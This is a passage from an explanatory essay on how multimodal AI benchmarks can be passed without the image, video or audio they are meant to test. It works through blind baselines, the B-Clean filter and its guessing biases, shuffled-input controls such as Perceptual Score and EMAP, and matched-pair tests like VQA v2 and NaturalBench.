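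### A chest X-ray model without X-rays

The most striking result from a trained blind model concerns chest X-rays. *ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduced about 696,000 four-option questions on 160,000 X-ray studies. GPT-4o wrote the questions from radiologists' reports, without the images. The best VLM tested in the paper, MedGemma, scored 83.24%.

In *MIRAGE*, a Stanford group fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with three billion parameters, on 100,000 of ReXVQA's public training questions with the images removed. On the held-out test, it outperformed all the frontier multimodal models in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. Qwen2.5-3B came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test.

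This shows that a model can score very high on ReXVQA using only the text of the questions and options. Beating radiologists on this test therefore doesn't show that a VLM can read X-rays. Some of the clues probably come from questions about absent findings, which make up over a third of the total. Radiologists' reports tend to rule out the same few conditions, so a model could learn which options are usually correct.

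MedGemma and the other VLMs may still have used the X-rays, since a model could reach the same score by reading them. The result also isn't evidence that a small language model has more knowledge of radiology than doctors, because the model was trained on 100,000 examples of how GPT-4o phrases right and wrong options, and the doctors presumably had no such practice.

The human average used for comparison is also a poor estimate of how well radiologists would do. According to Pal and colleagues, it comes from three residents, doctors still training as specialists, who answered questions on 200 cases. They scored 65.66%, 69.70% and 77.27%, a spread of almost 12 points.

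### B-Clean

The Stanford group also propose B-Clean, a filter for existing tests. Researchers first run every model in the comparison on the whole test in mirage mode, leaving out the images but asking the questions as if they were there. They then delete every question that any model got right and compare the models' scores on the remaining questions, this time with images. They can also train a text-only model on the deleted questions and any public training set, then delete whatever else it can answer, but the group skipped this step.

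They applied B-Clean to three benchmarks, using GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro. The table shows each model's accuracy with images before and after the filtering.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
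| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

Gemini-3-Pro came first every time. GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped places on MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro, which the group take as a sign that answers from text had inflated the original rankings. The swap on MedXpertQA-MM means little, because the two models were only 0.4 points apart before the filtering and 2.0 points apart after it, a gap of about ten questions. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 went from eight points ahead to one point behind. The final gap is only about five questions, but the loss of an eight-point lead is probably too large to be noise.

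### How many questions a filter removes by luck

Some of the deleted questions did need the image, because a model can guess correctly. Suppose that every question in a test needs the image and has *k* options. A model that guesses at random gets a question wrong with probability 1 − 1/*k*. B-Clean keeps a question only if all three models get it wrong, so if they guess independently:

share of questions kept = (1 − 1/*k*)³

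This comes to 51% for five options and 42% for four, so B-Clean would remove about half of a flawless five-option test and more than half of a four-option one. Adding models would remove even more questions. With ten models, only 11% of the five-option test would remain.

The filter kept 23–26% of the questions, well below the share that would remain if the models had only guessed at random, so the text clearly helped them. But the share removed, 74–77%, greatly overstates the share of questions that don't need the image.

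Real models don't guess independently, which changes the calculation. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, 2026) compared three models on MMStar, a four-option test. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64–74% of cases, compared with 26–27% when the researchers shuffled the answers among questions. The models had the images, but their blind guesses probably coincide too. If all three models always made the same guess, a flawless test would keep 80% of its questions if each had five options and 75% if each had four.

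The overlap between the models' correct blind answers hints at how the text helped them. On MMMU-Pro, each model got a little under half of the questions right without the images. If the models' correct answers had been independent of one another, about 251 questions would have survived, but 428 did. The models tended to get the same questions right, as they would if the text of particular questions pointed to the answer. On MicroVQA, the same calculation gives 219 surviving questions, and the actual number was 240. There the text seems to have improved the models' odds on many questions without revealing the answer to most of them.

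### Why a cleaned score can fall below chance

The filter also distorts scores on the remaining questions. It keeps only questions that every model answered wrong without the image, so a model that can't make out the image and repeats its blind answer is certain to be wrong.

Suppose two models take a test of five-option questions, all of which require the image. Both can read the answer from half of the images. On the rest, one model repeats the answer it gave without the image, and the other makes a new random guess.

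| When the model can't read the image | Full test | Cleaned test |
|---|---|---|
| It repeats its blind answer | 60% | 50% |
| It guesses afresh | 60% | 60% |

The two models read images equally well, but the filter makes one score ten points lower than the other. If neither could read any images, their scores on the cleaned test would be 0% and 20%.

GPT-5.1's score on the cleaned MicroVQA fits this pattern. *MicroVQA* (Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the test, puts chance at 22.0%. *MIRAGE* describes the test as having five options, which would put chance at 20%, but some questions have only four. GPT-5.1 answered 37 of the 240 remaining questions correctly (15.4%), while random guessing would get about 53. A random guesser would do that badly only about one time in a hundred. The two Gemini models scored almost exactly at chance.

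These results don't mean that these models can't read microscope images. If GPT-5.1 always fell back on its blind answer when it couldn't use the image, then it used the image to answer 15.4% of the remaining questions. If it sometimes made a new guess instead, the share is lower. We can't tell from the score alone which it did.

The Stanford group rightly warns against treating cleaned scores as absolute measures and recommends them only for comparing the models used in the filtering. But differences in how models guess distort that comparison too.

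The filter is also likely to keep questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong with or without the image. Suppose 5% of a test's questions have wrong keys. If the filter keeps nearly all of them but deletes three quarters of the test, they will make up nearly 20% of what is left. Degtiarev and colleagues found 134 of MMStar's 1,500 questions on which all readable model answers agreed with each other but not with the key. They treat these only as candidates for human review, because models share mistakes.

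Removing the questions that models answer correctly without the images can create a new shortcut. On a two-option test, the correct answer to every remaining question is the option those models didn't choose. A program with access to their answers could score 100% without the images.

### Which questions should go

Burgess and colleagues dispute that a correct blind answer proves a question doesn't need the image. A model asked what colour the grass is in a picture may correctly guess green without seeing the picture, but the grass could have been brown, so they would keep the question. They think a question fails to test vision if it describes the image too fully, such as "what color is the green grass?", or if its wrong options are implausible.

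Brown and colleagues define a shortcut as something that makes the image redundant, so by their standard the grass question fails whenever the grass is green. A correct answer about green grass is indeed poor evidence that a model used the image. But a filter that removes all the green lawns and keeps the brown ones reverses the usual prior, and a model that favours unusual answers will then do well without using the image. Keeping some lawns of each colour avoids this.

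### Fairer filters

One improvement is to run each model blind several times. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive visual reasoning, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra three times on each of 522 tasks without the images or videos. The model passed 67 tasks at least once, but only four all three times. Deleting every task it passed at least once would remove 13% of the test, while deleting only those it passed every time would remove less than 1%.

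Repeating a question only removes luck that varies between runs. A model that always answers "no" to yes/no questions will be right in every run when the correct answer is no. Reordering the options, as Kołos and colleagues did with their Polish questions, corrects for a preference for a particular letter, but not for a preference for the most plausible-sounding option.

Another approach is to delete only the questions that every model answers correctly without the image. *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese test, removed the 497 questions that all five of its commercial models answered this way. All five scored lower on the remaining questions, and their ranking stayed the same. If five models guessed independently on a four-option question, they would all be right about one time in a thousand, so this rule deletes few questions by luck. But it keeps any question that even one model fails to answer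 blind.

None of these changes fully removes the penalty for repeating a blind answer. To remove it, researchers should filter with models they don't intend to rank, so that a ranked model's blind answers to the remaining questions can be right as well as wrong. Some distortion will remain because models often make the same guesses, but it should affect the ranked models more evenly.

When Burgess and colleagues built the MicroVQA benchmark, they first had a language model turn experts' questions into multiple-choice ones. GPT-4o scored 82.7% on these without the images and 85.1% with them. They then used an automated system to rewrite the questions. One language model answered a question without the image and explained how it had done so, and another rewrote the question and its wrong options to block that strategy. They repeated this until the blind model failed or the system stopped without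 succeeding. They used GPT-4o and Claude-3.5-Sonnet as the blind models.

This rewriting reduced GPT-4o's accuracy with images by 41% of its earlier value. The reduction was between 35% and 38% for o1, which is also from OpenAI, and for two models from companies that had no part in the rewriting. Claude-3.5-Sonnet's reduction was also in that range, at 37%, even though it had been one of the blind models. The extra penalty for having been a blind model is therefore modest, and clear only for GPT-4o. B-Clean probably creates a larger penalty, since it guarantees that each ranked model's blind answers are wrong.

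### How filtered tests age

MMStar and MMMU-Pro are earlier benchmarks whose creators removed questions that models could answer from text alone. Degtiarev and colleagues checked MMStar by running three models on it, InternVL3-8B, Ristretto-3B and gpt-5-nano. On 303 of the 1,500 questions (20.2%), the models' average accuracy was the same with and without the images.

That could easily happen by chance, so the researchers shuffled the blind results among the questions 999 times and counted the matches again. The shuffled results matched 17.0% of the time on average, which leaves an excess of only 3.2 points. The excess was largest in mathematics (6.6 points) and in science and technology (7.5 points), where general knowledge is most likely to help. All three models were wrong both times on 164 of the 303 questions, and all three answered correctly without the image on just 26.

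By this measure, MMStar's filtering has held up well, but the audit used small models, and larger ones might answer more questions correctly without the images. One of the audited models, gpt-5-nano, also gave no readable choice on 67.5% of questions without the images, compared with 10.3% with them. The questions it left unanswered could still be easy to guess.

MMMU-Pro has fared worse. Without the images, the three commercial models that the Stanford group used for B-Clean still scored nearly twice the chance level on it. A filter catches only the questions that its models can answer blind, and later models have more general knowledge and may have trained on the published questions. Researchers therefore need to repeat the blind runs whenever they use a filtered test to evaluate new models.

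## Shuffling inputs

A missing or blank image can itself change how a model behaves, so researchers sometimes give the model a real image from another question in the same test. The input then looks ordinary, except that the image doesn't match the question.

The choice of control can change the conclusion completely. In *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026), models chose actions from pictures of roads. SmolVLM, a small model, made the same choice 90% of the time when a grey rectangle replaced the road, but only 10% of the time when it received no image. The text-only run makes the image look crucial, yet the model hardly used what was in it. MiniCPM-V-4.5 never kept its choice when it received a blank image, noise or text alone, but kept it 98.6% of the time with a picture of a different scene. It apparently needed an image of a road, but not of any particular road.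 (The same action may have suited most of the scenes, so this doesn't prove that the model ignored them.)

### Running the test

Researchers first score the model with each question's own image. They then shuffle the images among the questions, leave the questions, options and prompt unchanged, and score the replies against the original answers. A single shuffle may help or hurt the model by chance, so they average the results over several shuffles.

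The spread between permutations measures only how much the result varies with the random pairing of inputs and questions, not how much it would change with a different sample of questions. To estimate the second, researchers can use a bootstrap. They draw questions at random from the test, with replacement, until they have a new test of the same size, then recalculate the drop in accuracy, and repeat this thousands of times. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (Rahman, 2026) uses both methods for video models. It runs the main shuffled conditions with three permutations, treats differences below about 2.5 points as noise, and uses 10,000 bootstrap resamples for its most important comparisons.

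If the test counts changed answers rather than lost accuracy, researchers also need to know how often the model's answer changes when the input stays the same. In the study of road pictures, Kimi K3 chose a different action for 79.2% of images when given a picture of another scene. But its choice also changed 79.2% of the time when it was given the same image twice, so the swap had no measurable effect.

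### The Perceptual Score

Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, turned this procedure into a standard measure. For each question, they take 1 if the model is right with its own image and 0 if it is wrong, then subtract the share of borrowed images with which it is right. They average the results over all questions and divide by a normalising factor, Z:

Perceptual Score = (accuracy with own images − accuracy with borrowed images) / Z

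Here is an invented test of four questions, with five borrowed images for each.

| Question | Own image | Right with borrowed images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it daytime? | Right | 4 of 5 | 0.2 |
| How many dogs are there? | Right | 1 of 5 | 0.8 |
| What colour is the bus? | Right | 1 of 5 | 0.8 |
| Is the man smiling? | Wrong | 2 of 5 | −0.4 |
| Average | 75% | 40% | 0.35 |

Gat and colleagues propose two choices of Z. One is the model's own accuracy, which gives 35/75, or 47%. The other is 100% minus the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. If that answer is right 30% of the time, the result is 35/70, or 50%.

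The two versions can rank models differently. On VQA v2, accuracy fell from 68.97% to 36.46% for LXMERT, a model pretrained on many image–text pairs, and from 54.33% to 27.90% for LMH, a model designed to rely less on the wording of questions. Dividing the drop by the gap to a perfect score puts LXMERT well ahead (47.4% to 38.5%) because LXMERT is better at the task, while dividing it by each model's accuracy puts LMH slightly ahead (48.6% to 47.2%).

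Neither version fully corrects for guessing. On yes/no questions, LXMERT scored 85.30% with the right images and 64.58% with borrowed ones, a drop of only 24% relative to its original accuracy. From results like this, Gat and colleagues conclude that models mostly ignore the image on yes/no questions. But always giving the most common answer would have scored 49.49%. LXMERT beat that baseline by 35.8 points with the right images and lost 20.7 of those points, or 58%, with the wrong ones. By the same calculation, LMH lost 88% of a much smaller lead.

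The paper also reports that newer, more accurate models tend to perceive images less. Its VQA v2 figures don't show this, since LXMERT was the most accurate of the four models tested and lost the most points when the images were wrong. The claim fits CSS much better. CSS was the most accurate of three models on VQA-CP, a version of the dataset whose usual answers differ between training and testing. Its accuracy on yes/no questions fell only from 83.11% to 82.52% when the images were wrong.

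Researchers can shuffle any part of the input in this way. In SocialIQ, a model receives a video, a question and a proposed answer, and judges whether the answer is correct. The best model that Gat and colleagues tested with all three inputs scored 67.4%. Its accuracy fell to 64.4% when they shuffled the videos and 65.2% when they shuffled the questions. Shuffling the answers reduced it to 57.1%, the same score as always giving the same reply. This result led them to notice that correct answers tended to be positive in tone, a flaw in the dataset that let an off-the-shelf program for detecting positive and negative language score 66.7% from the answers alone.

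### When the borrowed image fits or misleads

Shuffling sometimes pairs a question with a new image that supports the same answer as the original. Suppose that 90% of the photographs in a test were taken by day, and that a model always answers correctly when asked whether a photograph was taken by day. With shuffled images, its answers would still match the original answers 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Its Perceptual Score divided by its accuracy would be 18%, although its answers depend entirely on the image.

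Shuffling can understate how heavily a model relies on an input, because some of the replacements have the right label by chance. *SHAPE* (Hu, Li and Zhou, 2022) measured this effect on tweets labelled as positive, negative or neutral. One model that received both the text and the picture of each tweet scored 95.01%, about the same as a model that received only the text. Replacing the text with that of another tweet gave an average Perceptual Score for text of 65%. The score was about zero when the other tweet had the same label and 97% when it had a different one. About a third of the replacements had the same label, which lowered the average.

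Hu and colleagues recommend reporting the two cases separately. This is easy when every input has a single label, but harder in visual question answering, because a photograph that came with a question about a bus usually has no recorded answer to a question about the time of day.

A borrowed image can also make the model seem more dependent on images than it is, by suggesting a wrong answer. On questions with numerical answers, LXMERT's accuracy fell from 52.73% to 14.55% with borrowed images, below the 19.01% it would have scored by always giving the most common number. It probably counted what was in the wrong picture, so part of the drop comes from misleading evidence rather than the loss of useful evidence.

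*Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) isolates this kind of interference by asking models to rate how concrete a word is or how easily it brings an image to mind, a task that requires no picture. Models generally made larger errors when the prompt included a photograph meant for another word than when it included a white image or no image. Results were mixed when the photographs were compared with noise images.

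### What each replacement reveals

Each replacement removes the evidence but has its own side effect.

| Replacement | What a high score suggests | What else can lower the score |
|---|---|---|
| No image | The text is enough | The model declines, or handles text-only questions differently |
| Noise | The text is enough when some image is present | The input is unlike anything in training |
| Image from another question | The model doesn't need this particular image | The image suggests a wrong answer |

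A high score with a borrowed image is the hardest of the three to interpret, because the image may happen to suit the question. Comparing it with the score without an image helps. If a model does badly without an image but well with a borrowed one, the presence of an image probably matters more than its content. MiniCPM-V-4.5, for example, kept its choices only when it was given an image of some road. If a model does well without an image but badly with a borrowed one, the borrowed images are probably misleading it.

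Shuffled inputs can mislead a model, but the effect on accuracy can be small. *Mizar* (2026) tests two small audio models on MMAU, a test of audio understanding, after replacing each recording with either silence or an unrelated recording of the same general kind. Silence lowered the accuracy of the model Mizar by 8.2 points, and the unrelated recording lowered it by 9.2. For the other model, Mellow, the drops were 5.8 and 6.5 points. The unrelated recordings therefore lowered accuracy by at most about one point more than silence did.

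A compromise is to use a real photograph that has nothing to do with the task. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) tested models with the X-ray removed, replaced with noise of about the same average brightness and contrast, or replaced with a photograph of a cat. Unlike another patient's X-ray, the cat photograph can't happen to show the disease in the question. The drawback is that a model may detect that the photograph is irrelevant and stop answering normally.

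### Does the model combine the image and the text?

A model can use both the image and the text without relating one to the other. Suppose a model judges the mood of a social media post by scoring the photograph and the caption separately and adding the scores. Replacing the photographs with ones from other posts would lower its accuracy, so its Perceptual Score would be positive. But a model that worked this way could not answer questions about pictures well, because the same photograph should count towards "yes" for one question and "no" for another.

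Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, devised a test for this, which they call the empirical multimodally-additive projection (EMAP). Let f(t,v) be the score a model gives to an answer for text t and image v. They run the model on every text with every image, including all the mismatched pairs, then replace each score with:

f′(t,v) = mean of f(t,·) over all images + mean of f(·,v) over all texts − overall mean

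The first term is the text's average contribution, and the second is the image's. Both include the overall mean, so the formula subtracts it once. (One equation in the paper adds it instead, but the algorithm and the proof subtract it.) Hessel and Lee prove that, of all sums of a text score and an image score, this one has the smallest squared error relative to the original model over all the pairs.

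In the invented example below, a positive score means "yes" and a negative one means "no". The model answers all four combinations correctly.

| | Picture of a cat | Picture of a dog | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is this a cat?" | 5 | −1 | 2 |
| "Is this a dog?" | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With either picture, the new score is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2 for the cat question and 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 for the dog question. The scores no longer reflect whether the question matches the picture, only a tendency to say "yes" when asked about cats.

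If accuracy drops after this replacement, the model combined the two inputs in a way that addition cannot reproduce. LXMERT fell from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQA v2, and from 60.3% to 41.0% on GQA, another test with questions about images. It still did much better than giving the same answer to every question (23.4% and 18.1%), which suggests that the text or the image alone was useful for some questions.

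The results were very different on seven tasks built from social media posts, such as judging the sentiment of tweets or the intent behind Instagram posts. The replacement lowered the score of each task's best model by at most 0.2 points on six tasks and by 2.4 points on the seventh. In one of the sentiment tasks, a model capable of combining text and images scored 80.9%, against 76.1% for a simple additive model. The more capable model still scored 80.7% after the replacement, so its advantage apparently came almost entirely from finding better text and image scores to add, rather than from combining the two.

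A model may need both inputs even if its EMAP score is unchanged. Suppose the right answer is "yes" only if both the caption and the photograph are cheerful. A model can get this right by giving each cheerful input one point and answering "yes" when the total is two. Hessel and Lee note that addition can reproduce 14 of the 16 possible rules for combining one yes/no fact from the text with one from the image, all except the two that depend on whether the facts match. But when they sampled over five million random rules involving three facts from each input, addition could not reproduce any of them perfectly.

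EMAP also takes a lot of computation. A test of 500 questions needs 250,000 text–image pairs, so Hessel and Lee used random subsets of 500 questions for VQA v2 and GQA. The method requires a numerical score for each possible answer, which makes it awkward to use with models that return only text. Because nearly all the pairs are mismatched, the averages depend on how the model handles pictures that don't fit the question.

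### Shuffling video frames

Researchers can also keep the right input and scramble its parts. For video, they usually shuffle the frames or show only one. *What Happens When* (2025) reports that models of two sizes kept over 82% of their accuracy on nine video benchmarks when the frames were shuffled. Like the mirage score, this ratio includes lucky guesses. If a model scores 60% on four-option questions and keeps 82% of that accuracy, it keeps 69% of its advantage over chance.

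*Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks* (Feng, Lai and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to sort the questions in seven benchmarks. If both models answered a question correctly without the video, it counted as answerable from text. If both were right with the frames in order and again after two random shuffles, it counted as needing the video but not its order. If either model was right with ordered frames and wrong with shuffled ones, the question counted as temporal. Depending on the benchmark, 9–35% of questions were answerable from text, 21–38% needed the video but not its order, and 9–23% were temporal. The rest, which reached 47% on one benchmark, fitted none of these groups.

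Even the small temporal group probably includes many lucky guesses. If both models made a new random guess each time they saw a four-option question, at least one would be right with the frames in order and wrong with both shuffles about 26% of the time. But questions that are too hard for both models end up in the leftover group, even if they depend on order. The percentages therefore depend on what these two models could answer as much as on what the questions require.

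Rahman measured separately how much models benefit from seeing several frames and from seeing them in order. He tested two model families, Molmo2 and Qwen3-VL, on TempCompass, which has 1,580 multiple-choice questions about short videos. The table shows how many points of accuracy the models gained from the full video over one frame and over shuffled frames.

| Subject of question | Gain over one frame (Molmo2 / Qwen3-VL) | Gain over shuffled frames (Molmo2 / Qwen3-VL) |
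|---|---|---|
| Change in an attribute | 46 / 52 | 37 / 37 |
| Order of events | 29 / 21 | 33 / 30 |
| Direction | 17 / 19 | 14 / 12 |
| Speed | 11 / 11 | 5 / 1 |
| Action | 9 / 5 | 1 / 1 |

Seeing several frames improved accuracy on questions about speed, but having them in the right order hardly helped. On questions about the order of events, accuracy was higher with the single frame than with the shuffled video. Rahman explains that he used the first frame, which shows which event came first.

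A drop in accuracy after shuffling frames shows that their order mattered, but not that the model inferred the order from the images. Models also receive a position number with each frame's visual tokens, and sometimes a written timestamp. Rahman found that shuffling only the position numbers lowered Molmo2's accuracy nearly as much as shuffling the frames did, but lowered Qwen3-VL's by only 3–6 points.

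He then reversed the frames but kept the position numbers of the original video. On four-option questions about the direction of movement, the larger Qwen3-VL model gave the answer that matched the reversed frames 65% of the time and the answer that matched the original video 5% of the time. For the Molmo2 model of the same size, the figures were 8% and 67%, so it mostly described a movement it had not been shown. Both families had gained about the same from the full video on TempCompass, and an ordinary shuffling test would not have revealed this difference between them.

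### When an unchanged score is harmless

If the questions don't depend on order, shuffling the inputs may not change a model's score. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 questions about brief events for *Moment-Video* and tested three models with the frames in order and shuffled.

| Model | All questions | Counting events | Whether an event occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27.3% → 19.4% | 21.4% → 11.0% | 28.9% → 29.6% |
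| InternVL3.5-30B | 17.8% → 15.4% | 14.2% → 10.8% | 17.8% → 18.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 24.4% → 19.2% | 17.2% → 8.1% | 32.6% → 34.1% |

Shuffling lowered accuracy on counting questions because repeated events are hard to tell apart when their frames are mixed up. It didn't lower accuracy on questions about whether something happened, but the models were still using the video to answer them. When Liu and colleagues removed the frames showing the key event from a subset of the videos, accuracy on these questions fell by 10 to 15 points in all three models. The subset had only 40 questions of this type, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

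*Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) reports that shuffling video frames hardly affected the models it tested, and calls this "definitive evidence" that they treat a video as an unordered bag of frames. That claim may be too strong, because people can recognise many emotions from a single photograph, so the order of the frames may not have mattered. Some of the models also had little accuracy to lose. Video-LLaVA's average score on one dataset fell from 0.087 to 0.081, but it had scored zero on seven of the eleven emotions before the shuffling.

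*Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (2025) instead treats an unchanged score as a strength. It randomly dropped or shuffled frames in 200 videos and ranked the Gemini 1.5 models as the most robust because their accuracy didn't fall. It counted the Claude models' larger drops against them, though it acknowledges that these models may rely more on precise timing. A stable score is a strength only if the original answer is still correct after the shuffling, which researchers have to establish for each question.

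### Scrambling a still image

*Beyond Semantics* (2025) shuffled the visual tokens of LLaVA-1.5-7B just before they reached the language model. Accuracy fell only slightly on four benchmarks, including GQA and CV-Bench, which has questions about spatial relations. The paper concludes that the model treats an image largely as a bag of tokens.

The language model may make little use of token order, but the result doesn't show that the whole system ignores layout. The image encoder had already processed the picture with every patch in its place, so each token could carry information about its position and surroundings. Shuffling tiles of the picture before encoding would be a harsher test. The benchmarks may also require little spatial detail, since accuracy on three of them fell only slightly even when the researchers compressed the image into a single token.

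### Replacing the sound

Audio benchmarks have the same problem with priors. *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (Foo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that eight audio models kept 60–72% of their scores on three benchmarks when given no audio. Only 3.0–4.2% of the questions that needed audio required the whole clip. A fragment was enough for the rest, much as a single frame is enough for many video questions.

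Replacing recordings with noise can affect two models very differently on the same questions. In *MMAU-Pro* (2025), it lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B from 52.2% to 30.6%, but that of Audio Flamingo 3 only from 51.7% to 47.2%. Random guessing would score 23.4%. The paper concludes that the questions contain few exploitable language cues. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's result fits that conclusion, but Audio Flamingo 3's contradicts it, because the model kept 84% of its advantage over chance without the relevant audio.

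Careful review doesn't always remove these cues. *MMAR* (2025) instructed question writers, reviewers and inspectors to make sure that nobody could answer from the text alone. All the models tested did worse when noise replaced the audio, but Qwen-2.5-Omni still scored slightly above chance.

Researchers can also replace a recording with a written description to test whether a question requires information that is hard to put into words. According to *AuDiR* (2026), STAR-Bench found that machine-written captions lowered scores by only 5.9% on MMAU and 9.0% on MMAR, but by 31.5% and 35.2% on its own questions about timing, space and physics.

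In videos with sound, a test can target the mismatch between sound and picture directly. *When Vision Speaks for Sound* (2026) muted the soundtrack, shifted it in time or swapped it for another to find out whether models check the sound or infer it from the picture. A model that describes barking in a muted video of a dog is clearly wrong, whereas a model that answers an ordinary question correctly with the wrong soundtrack may just have been lucky.

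## Matched pairs of images with different answers

An image borrowed from another question may happen to fit the new question, and usually nobody has recorded the correct answer for that combination. Researchers can avoid both problems by deliberately choosing the second image to form a counterfactual pair, in which two similar images share one question but have different correct answers.

### How VQA v2 pairs photographs

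Goyal and colleagues made matched pairs on a large scale when they expanded the original VQA dataset into VQA v2 (2017). They used an image-recognition network, VGGNet, to find the 24 photographs most similar to each original. A paid worker saw these 24 with the question and its original answer, and picked one for which the question made sense but had a different answer. "What is the woman doing?", for example, makes sense only if there is a woman in the picture. Ten other workers then answered the question about the new photograph, and their most common answer became the answer for that photograph. VQA v2 has about 1.1 million combinations of image and question, nearly twice as many as the original.

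The table shows how models did on the old data and on the balanced data of VQA v2.

| Model | Trained and tested on old data | Trained on old, tested on balanced | Trained and tested on balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 27.38% | 24.04% | 24.04% |
| Question only | 48.21% | 41.40% | 43.01% |
| Similar design, with the image | 54.40% | 47.56% | 51.62% |
| Winner of the 2016 VQA challenge | 60.36% | 54.22% | 59.14% |

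Goyal and colleagues conclude from the drop between the first two columns that the models had relied on priors. The question-only model never received a photograph, so its 6.8-point loss can't be explained by the new photographs being harder to interpret. The two models that received images lost 6.8 and 6.1 points, about what we would expect if they had lost the same help from priors. The challenge winner's loss was largest on yes/no questions, where its accuracy fell from 81.20% to 70.40%.

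Training on pairs seems to have made the models use the images more. When only the test changed, the image added about 6.2 points (the difference between the second and third rows). After training on the balanced data, it added 8.6 points. Some of the recovery in the last column came from the size of the balanced training set, which was about twice as large as the original. With a balanced set of the original size, the challenge winner scored 56.08%, so roughly three of the five points it regained came from having more data.

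### What a pair guarantees

A program that reads only the question and gives it a fixed answer, like the model that always answered "2" in the earlier worked example, gets at most one member of each pair right. On a test made entirely of pairs, it therefore scores zero on complete pairs and at most 50% on individual items.

A question-only program that answers at random can do better on pairs. Let *p* be the probability that it gives the first image's correct answer and *r* the probability that it gives the second's. The two answers are different, so *p* + *r* can't exceed 1, and the program still gets at most half the items right on average. If it draws its two answers independently, it gets both right with probability *p* × *r*, which is at most 1/4, when both probabilities are one half. A question-only program therefore completes at most a quarter of the pairs on average.

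The limit holds only if the model receives the two images in separate conversations. Otherwise it could answer "yes" to one image and "no" to the other, and get half the pairs right by chance.

This argument applies to every prior that comes from the text, including answer frequencies and general knowledge, because the text is the same for both images. It doesn't apply to a model that has memorised the photographs or uses an irrelevant part of the image. If the answer for every beach photograph in a test were "yes", a model could complete pairs by recognising sand.

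Accuracy on individual items makes poor use of the pairs, because it mixes two different outcomes:

item accuracy = share of pairs with both right + ½ × share with exactly one right

A model with 50% item accuracy may have answered correctly for exactly one image in every pair, as a program that always gives the same answer would. It may also have gotten both right in half the pairs and neither in the rest. Pair accuracy, the share of pairs with both answers right, is 0% in the first case and 50% in the second.

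The standard score for VQA v2 is nevertheless item accuracy. Goyal and colleagues also reported results by pair for one model, HieCoAtt. Trained on the old data, it had an item accuracy of 50.31% on the balanced test, but it got both answers right in only 13.5% of pairs and gave identical answers in 59.9%. After training on balanced data, it got both right in 17.7% and gave identical answers in 49.4%. Its answer now changed with the image in about half the pairs, but in most of those at least one answer was wrong.

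### Two images and two texts

Later tests pair the text as well as the images. Each example in Winoground (2022) has two images and two captions, and the captions contain the same words in a different order ("the dog chases the man" and "the man chases the dog" would qualify). A model scores how well each caption matches each image. It earns the text score if it rates the right caption higher for each image, the image score if it rates the right image higher for each caption, and the group score if it does both.

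A model that ignored the images would favour the same caption both times and fail the text score. A model that assigned scores at random would pass the text score and the image score 25% of the time each. It would pass the group score only if the two correct combinations of image and caption received the two highest of the four scores, which happens by chance one time in six.

*NaturalBench* (2024) applies the same idea to questions. Each set has two images and two questions, and changing either the image or the question changes the right answer. The images come from pairs of captioned photographs that CLIP and BLIP-2, two models that match images with text, had mixed up. ChatGPT then wrote questions from the captions, and questions stayed in only if two people agreed on the answers. The main English part has 7,600 combinations of image and question, each with two possible answers.

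The test has three scores besides ordinary accuracy. Question accuracy requires answering one question correctly for both images, so it is the same as pair accuracy. Image accuracy requires answering both questions correctly for one image. Group accuracy requires all four answers to be correct, which would happen one time in 16 with random guessing.

The last column below is calculated from the first two. On two-option questions, a model that gives the same answer for both images always gets exactly one right, so the share of such pairs is twice the difference between item accuracy and pair accuracy. (This assumes that every reply is one of the two options.)

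| Model | Item accuracy | Pair accuracy | Group accuracy | Same answer for both images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2, 3B language model | 56.2% | 14.0% | 2.1% | 84% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | 68.9% | 39.6% | 14.8% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 64.4% | 39.6% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 67.5% | 47.3% | 31% |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1% | 73.4% | 55.1% | 25% |
| People | 97.5% | 94.6% | 92.1% | 6% |
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 25.0% | 6.3% | 50% |

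BLIP-2 scored better than chance on individual items but worse than chance on pairs, because it usually gave the same answer for both images. All five models got both answers wrong in fewer than 2% of pairs. When they gave different answers for the two images, they almost always matched each answer to the correct image. The best two models in the table date from 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to what the strongest models can do now.

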